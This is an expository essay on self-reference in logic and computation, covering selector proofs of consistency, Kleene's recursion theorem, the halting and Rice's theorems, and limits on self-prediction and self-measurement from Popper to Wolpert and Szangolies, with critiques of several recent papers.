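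If T is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory that leaves even one sentence unproved is consistent. T can prove this implication, so if it proved that some sentence was unprovable, it would also prove Con(T), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. For example, PA refutes 0 = 1, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in PA.

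For a consistent theory T that extends PA and whose axioms a program can list, the position is as follows.

| Subject | Can T express it? | What can T prove about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, such as the result of a substitution | yes | every correct answer |
| Proof checking: "n is the code of a proof of σ" | yes | every correct answer, yes or no |
| Provability: "σ has a proof" | yes | every correct yes, but never a no |
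| Truth of T's own sentences | not for all of them at once | that True(⌜σ⌝) is equivalent to σ, for limited classes of sentences |
| Consistency | yes, by Con(T) on the usual reading | each case "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", but not Con(T) |

### One sentence or infinitely many

The last row is in dispute. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that PA can verify its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert gave the word in the 1920s, when he was seeking an elementary proof that mathematics is free of contradiction. Artemov (2024) says in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that Hilbert treated consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation. A consistency proof in this sense consists of an operation that turns any derivation into a proof that the derivation contains no contradiction, together with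 a proof that the operation always works.

In arithmetic the series becomes the *consistency scheme*, the list of sentences "0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. A *selector proof* of the scheme consists of a computable function s, called the selector, and a single proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) is a PA-proof of the xth sentence. Given a derivation, Artemov's selector computes a bound on the complexity of its formulas. It then constructs a proof that uses a truth formula for formulas up to that bound to show that the derivation's axioms are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. Each derivation needs only a truth formula limited in this way, so the method does not require a single truth formula that works for every derivation, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

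PA thus proves that every sentence in the scheme has a proof, whereas Con(PA) states that every sentence in the scheme holds. For any particular number, such as 7, PA can go from the sentence having a proof to the sentence itself, because computing s(7) produces an actual proof that PA can use. To do this for all numbers at once, PA would need a general principle that whatever it proves is true, which it lacks. Grobner shows that a theory T can consistently contain the whole scheme together with the negation of Con(T). Such a theory has *nonstandard models*, which contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of which satisfies the formula for being the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No extra element corresponds to a real derivation, so Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency.

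The conclusion is open to a simple objection, though the mathematics is not in doubt. On the intended reading of arithmetic, the variables range only over 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Con(PA) is true exactly if PA is consistent. Nonstandard models show that PA cannot prove Con(PA), but they do not change its intended meaning. Goodstein's theorem, a useful comparison, states that certain number sequences grow enormously at first but always reach zero. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) lists it among the statements that PA proves through a selector but not as a single sentence. By Artemov's reasoning, the usual formula for Goodstein's theorem would also be stronger than the theorem.

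Chow (2019), responding in *Forward* to an early version of the proposal, found no new philosophical insight in replacing Con(PA) with a weaker scheme. Logicians had long known similar results. For example, the standard set theory ZF can prove, for each particular finite set of its axioms, that the set has a model, but if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the single statement that all such sets have models. In a related point, Grobner traces the mathematical core of the selector result to Pavel Pudlák's 1986 work on the lengths of proofs.

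A more serious worry is that selector proofs are too easy to obtain. Grobner gives one for any theory with enough arithmetic, including ZF. Given x, the selector tests whether x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the selector writes out the test as a formal proof that x is not such a code. If it is, the selector extends the coded proof into a proof that x is not such a code, since everything follows from a contradiction. The method therefore also works for an inconsistent theory. Richard Kimberly Heck had used the same reasoning in 2019 to show that a weak fragment of arithmetic proves the corresponding claim even about PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had criticized a notion that the original paper rejected.

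The 2026 paper calls a selector of this kind "gerrymandered" and requires the selector to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency, one that would fail if the theory were inconsistent. Deciding which proofs are genuine takes informal judgement, but Artemov replies that the usual view needs judgement too, since it must exclude Rosser's version of consistency. That is a fair reply, but the usual view only requires people to agree on a formula, after which any proof of it will do, while Artemov's view requires them to assess the proof as well.

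Gadsby takes no side on whether the scheme is the right notion of consistency, but proves a result showing that the existence of a selector proof alone establishes little. For a mechanically checkable property F, a theory T has a selector proof of F exactly when T proves that Con(T) implies "every number has F". If F is the property of not being the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T, then T need only prove "Con(T) implies Con(T)", which every theory proves. The same result implies that PA, if consistent, has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom, a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed earlier.

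Artemov uses another of Gadsby's results to explain what the second incompleteness theorem does forbid. Suppose all the proofs a selector produces used one fixed, finite set of PA's axioms. PA can prove that such a set never leads to a false conclusion, so it could turn the selector proof into a proof of Con(PA), which the theorem rules out. Any selector proof of PA's consistency must therefore use more and more axioms as the derivations become more complex.

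It is less clear whether selector proofs provide what Hilbert wanted. Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that Hilbert's programme was less about consistency than about trusting general statements whose individual cases anyone can check. Artemov's later paper addresses this kind of trust. Suppose PA proves that every number has a checkable property, but some number n lacks it. PA would then also prove that n lacks the property, which would give a concrete derivation of 0 = 1. The selector proof rules out every such derivation, so Artemov calls PA a "self-certified verification engine". But the selector rules out a given derivation by supplying another proof in PA, and an inconsistent PA would contain that proof too. The selector therefore lets someone who already trusts PA settle any particular derivation without going beyond PA's axioms, but its proofs are no more convincing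 to someone who doubts PA than any other proofs in PA.

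## What a program can compute about itself

The diagonal lemma gives a theory a sentence that refers to its own code. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a close counterpart for programs. The counterpart implies that a program can hold its own complete text and use it in any computation. It also gives a short proof that no program can predict the behaviour of every program.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

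Let {e}(x) be the result of running the program with code e on input x, and let f(e, x) be any computable function, possibly partial, of a code and an input. The *recursion theorem* states that there is a program with code z such that {z}(x) = f(z, x) for every x. A programmer can therefore write a program as if its own code were an extra input, and the theorem guarantees an equivalent program that doesn't need that input. For example, if f(e, x) is x plus the number of digits in e, then program z adds x to the length of its own code.

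The proof uses a mechanical operation S. Given a program t with two inputs and a value y, S(t, y) is the code of a program that runs t with the first input fixed at y and takes only the second input, x, so {S(t, y)}(x) = {t}(y, x). A programmer can do this by adding a line at the top of t that sets the first input to y.

1. Let e be the code of a program that, on inputs t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x).
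2. Let z = S(e, e).
3. Then {z}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

The expression S(t, t) puts a program's code into that same program, as d(n) did for formulas in the diagonal lemma. According to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010), Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines. When students asked how he had found it, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the operation S.

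Another form of the theorem says that if a computable function f maps every code to a code, some program e behaves exactly like program f(e), even though the two codes may differ. Higuchi gives the example f(n) = n + 1, for which the theorem implies that there are two consecutive codes whose programs compute the same function.

Yanofsky derives this form from Lawvere's scheme by treating f as a map on the functions that programs compute. This raises the same difficulty as the diagonal lemma did, since f can turn two programs that behave identically into programs that behave differently. Kleene's proof avoids this difficulty by working with codes.

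### A program that prints itself

If f(e, x) = e, the recursion theorem gives a program that outputs its own code for every input. Moschovakis uses the theorem to construct a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, which starts on a blank tape and writes out its own full description. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
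```

The first half of the line stores a string under the name s. The string is a template for the whole program, with a gap, written %r, for the string itself. The expression s % s fills the gap with a quoted copy of s and turns %% into %. The program prints the result, which is the complete line. The string never has to contain itself, because the program uses it both as the template and to fill the gap. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine used its description twice in much the same way.

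Once the program has its text, it can do other things with it. This version counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 51, which is the length of the line. Neither program reads its own file from the disk.

A program can even run its own text. By the recursion theorem, there is a program z that runs itself on its current input x and returns one minus the result, so {z}(x) = 1 − {z}(x). No whole number equals one minus itself, so z never returns anything. Each run starts another run of z and waits for it to finish. So a program can have its complete text and still be unable to find out what it will do by running that text first.

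### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof that no program can do this. Suppose H is a program that always gives the correct answer. We can then write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If p halts, q loops forever, and otherwise q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

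The recursion theorem makes the argument more direct. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) gives a version in which a program runs the supposed decider on its own description and its current input, then does the opposite of the answer. The decider therefore fails on a program that has a complete and correct description of itself. Even given such a description, no general method can answer every question about the program's behaviour.

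Hamkins and Nenu also use the recursion theorem to show that no program can take any two programs that print the decimal digits of numbers and print the digits of their sum. Suppose there were such an adding program. Let program a print 0.222… forever. Let program b start printing 0.777… while running the adding program on a and on b's own text. If the printed sum begins with 0, b switches to printing 8s, which pushes the true sum above 1. If the printed sum begins with 1, b switches to 0s, and the true sum falls below 1. If the adding program never prints a first digit, it also fails. The problem comes from representing numbers by their digits. Mathematicians now usually represent a computable number by a program that produces fractions closer and closer to it, and other programs can add numbers in that form.

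### Evaluators for partial and total functions

An *evaluator* takes the code of a program and an input, and returns what the program would return on that input. A single evaluator can do this for all programs, just as the Python interpreter runs any Python program. Such an evaluator U gives a representation table with a row for every partial computable function. The cell U(e, x) is empty if program e never halts on x.

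The diagonal argument does not produce a contradiction for this table because some of its cells are empty. The function h(n) = 1 − U(n, n) is computable, so it has a code k. If U(k, k) had a value, it would have to equal 1 − U(k, k), which is impossible. The cell is therefore empty, which means that program k runs forever on its own code.

That escape is not available for total functions. Suppose a computable function F(e, x) always returns 0 or 1, and every total computable function with those values appears as a row F(e, ·). Then the function 1 − F(n, n) is also total and computable, but it differs from each row n at input n. Higuchi concludes that no such F exists. As a result, if a programming language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, all its programs halt, but none of them can evaluate every program in the language.

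The argument also shows that no program can test whether any given program halts on every input. With such a test, one could build F by listing all programs and discarding those that fail it. Turing's main argument in 1936 was of this kind. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem, which is usually credited to Turing, nor its familiar proof. Turing's machines were supposed to print digits forever, and he asked whether one could test if a given program prints infinitely many. If so, one could list the programs that pass, flip the nth digit printed by the nth program, and so compute a sequence that is missing from the list.

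Turing's question is strictly harder than the halting problem, because even a device that solved the halting problem could not answer it in every case. Turing then showed that no program can decide whether another program ever prints a given symbol, a question that is almost the halting problem. Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

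### Rice's theorem

*Rice's theorem* extends the result to every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on the function a program computes. No program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

Yanofsky proves this with the recursion theorem. Suppose there is a decider, and let a be a program that has the property and b one that lacks it. We can then write a program that runs the decider on its own text, then behaves like b if the answer is yes and like a if the answer is no. The decider is wrong about this program either way.

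Higuchi shows directly that deciding whether a program returns 0 for every input would solve the halting problem. For any program e and input x, we can build a program P that ignores its own input, runs e on x, and returns 0 if that run ends. P returns 0 for every input if and only if e halts on x.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text or running time, which can have different answers for two programs that compute the same function. Some of these questions are easy to answer. For each of four questions, the table shows whether a single method can confirm every correct "yes" answer and whether one can confirm every correct "no" answer.

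| Question about a program | Every yes? | Every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Does its text contain the letter q? | yes | yes |
| Does it halt on input 5 within 1,000 steps? | yes | yes |
| Does it halt on input 5? | yes, by running it | no |
| Does it return 0 for every input? | no | no |

The last "no" in the table follows from the program P. If one method could confirm every case where a program fails to return 0 on some input, we could apply it to P to confirm every case where e never halts on x. The other "no" in that row follows from a different program, Q. On input n, Q runs e on x for n steps, then returns 1 if the run has ended and 0 if it has not. Q returns 0 for every input exactly if e never halts on x.

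### What remains provable about a given program

These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but many facts about particular programs can still be proved. For example, the explanation of the self-printing program above also proves that it halts. For any one program and input, either the program that always answers yes or the program that always answers no gives the right answer about halting, though we may not know which.

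Fixing the program does not always make the halting problem decidable if the input can vary. Davis defined a separate halting problem for each machine, which is to decide whether that machine halts on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu note that for a universal machine this is as hard as the general problem, because the machine's inputs include the codes of all other programs.

Formal proof cannot settle every case either. Suppose a program can list a theory's axioms, and everything the theory proves about halting is true. If the theory settled every case, a program could decide halting by searching through its proofs, which is impossible. So some program runs forever, but the theory cannot prove that it does. For Peano arithmetic (PA), one example is a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If PA is consistent, the search never ends, but by the second incompleteness theorem PA cannot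 prove this. The set theory ZF can prove it, because ZF proves that PA is consistent.

Some endless runs are easy to recognize. If a program without further input returns to the same state, memory included, it will repeat itself forever, and an observer who records each state will eventually notice. Hamkins and Nenu locate the difficulty in runs that neither end nor repeat a state, which are impossible on a machine with finite memory.

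### Finite machines and fixed budgets

A machine with ten on/off switches, fixed rules and no outside input has 1,024 possible states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has been in 1,025 states, counting the first, so it has repeated at least one. Because its rules are fixed, it will keep repeating the same cycle and never halt. A larger machine that can hold the ten switches and a counter can determine whether the smaller one halts by simulating it for 1,024 steps.

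So the halting problem is decidable in principle for any computer with fixed memory and no outside input, but the method is unworkable even for small computers. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

The diagonal argument applies again when time is limited. Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program and always stops within 1,000,000 steps. P is supposed to answer whether that program halts within 1,000,000 steps when given its own text as input. We can build a program D that runs exactly as P does until P would stop. D then loops forever if P would answer yes, and stops at that point if P would answer no.

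Suppose P and D both receive D's text as input. If P answers no after 600,000 steps, D goes through the same 600,000 steps and then stops, within the limit, so P was wrong. If P answers yes after 600,000 steps, D then enters its loop and is still running at step 1,000,000, so P was wrong again. The same happens if P takes any other number of steps up to 1,000,000. A predictor that is right about every program must therefore take more than 1,000,000 steps on the D built from it. Another predictor may be right about this D at once, for instance by always answering yes or always answering no, but it fails in the same way on its own D.

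A slower predictor can answer the question correctly by simulating each program for 1,000,000 steps. This takes longer than the run itself because the predictor has to look up each instruction and keep track of the simulated program's memory. If it takes 20 steps to simulate each one, the predictor needs about 20,000,000 steps. But by the diagonal argument, no predictor limited to 20,000,000 steps can correctly answer the corresponding question about 20,000,000 steps for every program.

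The argument works only if D is one of the programs P has to predict and D can get the prediction in time to act on it. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) applies the argument to controlling quantum devices. A deterministic predictor with a deadline cannot be right about every control protocol in a class if protocols can use the prediction during the same run. The paper attributes this limit to self-reference, not quantum randomness. The limit need not hold if the predictor hides its answer and no protocol has time to compute it.

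### Two claims from 2026

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) gives the same time bound, that deciding whether a machine halts within T steps takes at least T + 1 steps. Sung's proof assumes that finding a machine's state at step T requires going through every earlier step. This is often false. For example, we can tell without running it that a program that counts to a billion will still be running after 1,000 steps. The construction of D gives the bound without that assumption, but only for a predictor that has to handle every program.

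Sung also applies the bound to individual machines and concludes that a machine with time limit T cannot decide whether it will itself halt within T steps. This doesn't follow. For example, a program that prints "I halt within 1,000 steps" and stops after a few steps is correct about itself, because its author worked out the answer and put it in the text. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, which shows only that each general predictor fails on some program.

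The rest of Sung's paper describes a record of whether a machine has halted by step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on. Each stage adds one entry, so only the limit of all the stages covers every step. Sung takes this to be a transition from finite to infinite computation. But an ordinary program can compute any entry of the complete record by running the machine for that many steps. No program, however, can decide for every machine whether the record ever changes to "halted".

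*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026) makes a stronger claim whose hypotheses contradict each other. Altman numbers the machines and assigns each one the binary strings of a certain length, which is 2 for the first machine, 4 for the second and 16 for the third. If a machine accepts at least one of its strings, its "stage language" consists of the ones it rejects. Otherwise, its stage language is empty. According to the theorem, no computable method can produce, for every i, a program that recognizes the stage language of machine i.

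Altman assumes that each machine halts on all its assigned strings, so one can find out which strings a machine accepts by running it on every string of the right length. For the second machine this takes 16 runs. The method quickly becomes slow, but the theorem has no time limit. The proof, however, uses the recursion theorem, for which Altman assumes a numbering of all programs. Such a numbering includes programs that never halt on any input, so the two assumptions cannot both hold. Altman then uses the predictor theorem to derive P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, so that derivation fails as well.

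## The view that no agent can fully predict or observe itself

A program that can run its predictor can do the opposite of the prediction. The oldest arguments for a limit on self-knowledge apply this idea to people and physical machines, and are meant to hold even for an agent that knows every law of nature. Other arguments similarly conclude that no agent can fully measure a system it belongs to.

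### Popper's calculator and MacKay's diner

In 1950 Karl Popper asked whether a calculator that was given the laws of classical physics and never made a mistake could predict its own future results. It would need a description of its present state, but storing the description changes that state, so the description is always out of date. Calculation also takes time, so if the calculator predicts its next result by going through every step that leads to it, the prediction comes no sooner than the result.

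The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, called it a reasonable point that no calculator can predict its own future. The point is reasonable for a calculator that must answer every question about itself, but it does not cover single questions, since a program can correctly print that it will soon halt.

Izolda Takács defends a stronger conclusion, that self-prediction is objectively impossible and that scientific determinism therefore contradicts itself. This is right only if determinism means that a predictor inside the world could calculate every event in advance. A program that returns the opposite of its input is deterministic, and anyone can predict its output as long as they don't give it the prediction as input.

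Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that until a person decides, no prediction of her choice has an unconditional claim to her assent, even if onlookers can foresee that choice. Suppose a scientist with complete knowledge of a diner's brain predicts that she will order soup. If she hears the prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state from which the scientist calculated. The scientist could look for a prediction that allows for this change and will be right if she believes it. MacKay replied that such a prediction may be right only if she believes it, in which case she makes no mistake by rejecting it.

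In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) calls some of Popper's assumptions formally meaningless and says that control theory refutes MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot account for the effect of the agent's learning it. Engineers do routinely account for the effects of their own interventions. But MacKay had allowed for a prediction corrected for this effect, and his argument fails for a different reason. If soup is the only thing on the menu that a diner isn't allergic to, she will order it whether or not she believes the prediction that she will, so she would be wrong to reject that prediction. His argument works only when the agent's belief affects what she does.

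### Predictions that change the outcome

Economists had already stated the problem precisely. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished in 1954 between private predictions, which don't affect events, and public ones, which may. They asked when a public prediction can still come true. Let the *response function* R map each announced prediction p to the outcome that follows. The prediction is correct exactly when R(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of R.

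The same definition applies to an agent that sees a prediction of its own behaviour. If it can order only coffee or tea, it has one of four response functions.

| Order if shown "coffee" | Order if shown "tea" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee | coffee |
| tea | tea | tea |
| coffee | tea | both |
| tea | coffee | none |

Only the last agent makes every announced prediction wrong. Its response function is the flip from Lawvere's theorem, and we can see that it has no fixed point without using a representation table or a diagonal. The diagonal is needed when the agent has to produce the prediction itself. If agent a predicts that it will order E(a, a) and then orders R(E(a, a)), its prediction is right only if E(a, a) is a fixed point of R.

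*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* examines how common such cases are. Suppose an agent has n possible outputs, and we choose its response to each possible prediction independently at random, with all n outputs equally likely. Each response differs from the prediction with probability (n − 1)/n, so all n responses differ with probability ((n − 1)/n)^n. For two outputs this is 1/4, which matches the one row in four above. For three outputs it is 8/27, or about 30%, and for ten it is about 35%. As n grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

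If an agent has a separate response function for each question, the formula gives the expected share of questions on which no self-model, however powerful, can be right once the agent sees its prediction. *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* presents this as needing no independence assumption. That is true between questions, because the average of their probabilities is the same whether or not the events are independent. But the formula does assume that the agent's responses to different predictions of the same answer are independent. Suppose, for example, that the n outputs are arranged in a circle and the agent always responds with the output k places after the predicted one, where k is picked at random once per question. Each response is still equally likely to be any output, but there is no fixed point unless k is 0, so the probability of having none is (n − 1)/n. For ten outputs that is 90%,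 compared with the 35% the formula gives.

Real responses are not random either. An agent that ignores the prediction always has a fixed point, which is whatever it was going to do anyway. A calculator given 7 × 8 will return 56 even if it is first given the prediction 54. People also ignore most predictions of this sort, and when they react, they often do what was predicted. The share of at least 1/4 is an average over all possible response functions, although *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* describes it as an irreducible property of the system alone. A particular system's share can be anything from 0 to 1.

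The work supports its formula with simulations of random response functions, toy models and a proof of concept on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The simulations can only confirm the arithmetic. To measure the share for a language model, one could show it each possible answer to a question as a prediction of its own answer, and count the questions for which it never gives the answer shown. The share would be well below 37% for a model that tends to agree with its prompt. We could infer little about other models from results on one small model, since the share depends on how each model responds.

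### Continuous responses

Grunberg and Modigliani found a condition under which some public prediction must be correct. Suppose the outcome is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of people who vote, and R is continuous, so that small changes in the prediction cause only small changes in the outcome. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be below the prediction, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it. Because R is continuous, the outcome must equal the prediction for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, which gives the same guarantee for predictions made up of several numbers.

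For example, 80% of people might vote if nobody published a forecast, but a high forecast might persuade some of them that their vote is unnecessary. If a forecast of p leads to a turnout of R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, publishing 80% lowers turnout to 50%, whereas a forecast of 60% is correct. If R has a sudden jump, it may have no fixed point. When a car park fills to 30% if the forecast is at least 50%, and to 70% otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

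A fixed point can exist without forecasters ever finding it. If R(p) = 1 − p and forecasters always publish the probability that resulted from the previous forecast, a first forecast of 20% leads to 80%, the next forecast of 80% leads to 20%, and the forecasts alternate forever, although 50% would have been right. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that if a learner's predictions converge, they converge to a fixed point exactly when the average gap between the predictions and the resulting probabilities shrinks to zero. The predictions of a forecaster who publishes 80% every time also converge, but the gap stays at 60 percentage points.

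When the prediction is a single number, repeated halving finds a fixed point quickly. Each step keeps the half in which the outcome goes from above the prediction to below it, and ten steps locate the fixed point to within 0.001. For predictions with several components, *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* points out that finding a fixed point is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A continuous agent may therefore have a correct self-prediction that it can't find in a reasonable time. Brouwer's theorem also doesn't apply to a choice with no intermediate options, such as coffee or tea, unless the agent may randomize.

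### Self-confirming beliefs

Some response functions have several fixed points. If depositors expect 2% of them to withdraw their money, perhaps 2% will, and if they expect 95% to, perhaps 95% will. Either forecast would be correct if announced. Similarly, someone who predicts a sleepless night may lie awake because of the prediction. An agent can therefore be right about itself without discovering anything that was true before it made the prediction.

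Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, develop this into a claim about learning machines. They start from a programming language in which Kleene's recursion theorem holds. Programs then serve as beliefs about a process that has states, takes inputs, produces outputs and moves to new states. For every such process, they assign a belief to each state so that two conditions hold:

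- The belief gives the same output as the process in that state.
- When the process moves to a new state, running the belief produces the belief assigned to the new state.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic call such a belief complete because it already contains an explanation of every change that anyone might observe in the process. If the process is the real world, the belief is just an accurate simulation. It becomes suspect when the believer can also change the facts, or their interpretation, to fit the belief. Pavlovic and Pavlovic allow this, and compare such believers to estate agents who make an invalid claim to close a deal, confident that they can later support it with further claims.

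They expect automated learners to converge on theories that are "testable but unfalsifiable". Dusko Pavlovic's lecture course *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) similarly describes language-learning machines that go on to generate false beliefs and self-confirming theories. Under the two conditions above, a suitable belief exists for every process, including a fictional one. Whether a learner ends up with a belief about a fiction or about the world depends on how it learns and how much its errors harm it, and the conditions specify neither.

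### Measuring a system from inside

Predictions about an agent can go wrong because the agent reacts to them, but another limit does not depend on any reaction. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer shows that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or random.

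The core of the proof is short.

1. Let A be the observer and let O be a larger system of which A is a proper part. O then has two states, s and t, that differ somewhere outside A but leave A itself in the same state a.
2. Whatever A has recorded about O at a given moment is part of A's own state at that moment.
3. A therefore has the same record in s as in t, so the record cannot tell them apart.

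This argument relies on inclusion, not diagonalization. It doesn't apply A to a description of A, and it uses no negation. For finite systems, counting gives the same result, since nine switches cannot record every combination of positions of ten. But counting alone would not prove the result for infinite systems, because a part may have as many possible states as the whole. For example, one infinite decimal can encode two others by alternating their digits. The proof still works for such systems because it needs only two different states that look the same from A's position.

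Breuer's result sets no limit on self-observation if no two possible states of the whole system leave the observing part in the same state. If the tenth switch is wired to copy the ninth, for example, the ten switches have only 512 possible combinations of positions, and the first nine switches record all of them. Royce's perfect map of England is consistent with Breuer's result for the same reason, as long as no two possible Englands share the same map.

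As a corollary, observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. The result places only a weak limit on everyday self-knowledge. It implies that at least two states of the larger system look the same to the observer, but those states might differ only in the position of one molecule. People can still measure their own temperature, and an instrument outside the system can record what they miss.

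### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert wanted one limit that would cover prediction, observation and memory. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* consists of two functions on U. The *setup* X specifies how someone configures the device, including which yes-or-no question they ask. The *conclusion* Y is the device's answer, which must be yes in some histories and no in others. A device *infers* a quantity Γ if, for each possible value of Γ, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether Γ has that value.

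For every device, there is a quantity it cannot infer. Let Γ be yes in the histories where the device's answer Y is no, and no where Y is yes. If the device is asked whether Γ is yes, its answer is wrong in every history. Wolpert's example is a computer that displays a prediction about tomorrow. Let H be the set of states that the laws of physics will produce tomorrow from all of today's possible states in which the display reads "yes". The computer is asked whether tomorrow's state will lie outside H. If the laws are deterministic and reversible, the correct answer is yes exactly when the display does not read "yes". Neither extra computing power nor putting the correct answer into the program would help.

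Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that enough knowledge of the present would make the whole future predictable. The argument does not rely on chaos or quantum randomness. It also does not depend on the order of events, so the same limit applies to a device that records the past.

A second theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other if they can be set up independently, meaning that no setup of one rules out any setup of the other. If they could, someone could set up the first to always give the same answer as the second, and the second to always give the opposite answer to the first. Both setups are possible together, but no pair of answers satisfies both. Three devices can infer one another in a circle even if any two of them can be set up independently, but not if all three can.

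In Wolpert's probabilistic version, the two devices' accuracies trade off against each other. Suppose each device has two setups, chosen independently and with equal probability. A device's accuracy score is 1 if it is always right about the other and 0 if it does no better than chance. The product of the two scores is then at most 1/4. Both devices can be right 75% of the time, but Wolpert's formulas also imply that if one is always right, the other is right only half the time.

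Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can bring about any setup of another and correctly infer that device's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent. Wolpert jokingly includes this result in a "monotheism theorem", and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the result in a later version of the framework.

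These proofs use the fact that negation has no fixed point, but they do not need Lawvere's table, because a device does not have to receive its own description. This makes them very general, but the quantity a device cannot infer can be trivial. In the first theorem, it is the opposite of the device's answer, which anyone who can see the display can work out. Wolpert also concludes that no device can infer itself, but only because the definition requires it to answer correctly when asked whether its answer is no. Even a device that displays its own answer fails this test.

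Wolpert concedes that the limits are often irrelevant, since people usually want a device to infer particular quantities, not all of them, and for any one quantity there is a device that infers it. The theorems therefore rule out a predictor that is right about everything, including its own answers, but not one that is right about everything its users want to know.

### Lawvere's theorem in quantum physics

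*Epistemic Horizons* (Szangolies, 2020) applies Lawvere's theorem directly to measurement, in a plainer version of an argument from *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*. Szangolies numbers the possible states of a physical system and the yes-or-no measurements on it, and writes f(n, k) for the outcome of measurement n when the system is in state k. Szangolies then defines a new measurement whose outcome in state k is the opposite of f(k, k). If this measurement were number g on the list, its outcome in state g would have to be the opposite of itself, so it cannot be on the list.

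Szangolies concludes from this that some outcomes are unpredictable, and sees several features of quantum physics in the argument. In state g, either outcome of the new measurement would lead to a contradiction. This resembles a *superposition*, a quantum state that is neither definitely yes nor definitely no. Since a real measurement always gives some outcome, the system can no longer be in state g afterwards, which is similar to how measurement changes a quantum state.

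The argument assumes that there is a state for every measurement on the list. For example, a coin has two states but four yes-or-no properties: being heads, being tails, being either and being neither. A table with a row for each property and a column for each state gives every outcome correctly. The diagonal argument doesn't apply because the diagonal reaches only two of the four rows.

For a system with infinitely many states, the argument does produce a contradiction, but Cantor's theorem already explains it. There are more sets of states than whole numbers, so no numbered list of measurements can test for every set. The new measurement is missing from the list. It has no number g, so there is no state g in which its outcome would contradict itself, and its outcome can be definite in every state.

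*Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* supports the numbering by assuming that a program computes each measurement's outcomes. It also assumes that every set of states corresponds to a measurement. These assumptions conflict because there are fewer programs than sets of states. A classical physicist can drop the second assumption and allow only measurements that some program can simulate. By the argument about total functions, no single program could then simulate all of them, but each would still be predictable.

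Bohmian mechanics is a useful test of the diagonal argument because it gives every particle a definite position at all times and still makes the same predictions as standard quantum theory. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* replies that Bohmian outcomes depend on random initial positions throughout the universe, so no program can compute them. But this concedes that an outcome can be definite even when no program can predict it. The diagonal argument then shows at most a limit on computation, not that the system lacks a definite property.

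Szangolies gives two reasons why quantum theory itself avoids the contradiction, and both correspond to steps in Lawvere's proof. First, the proof must use the index g twice, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Roberts had found that copying is the only property of products that the proof needs. Second, the proof needs a map that changes every answer, but the quantum operation that swaps yes and no has a fixed point, because it leaves an equal superposition of the two unchanged.

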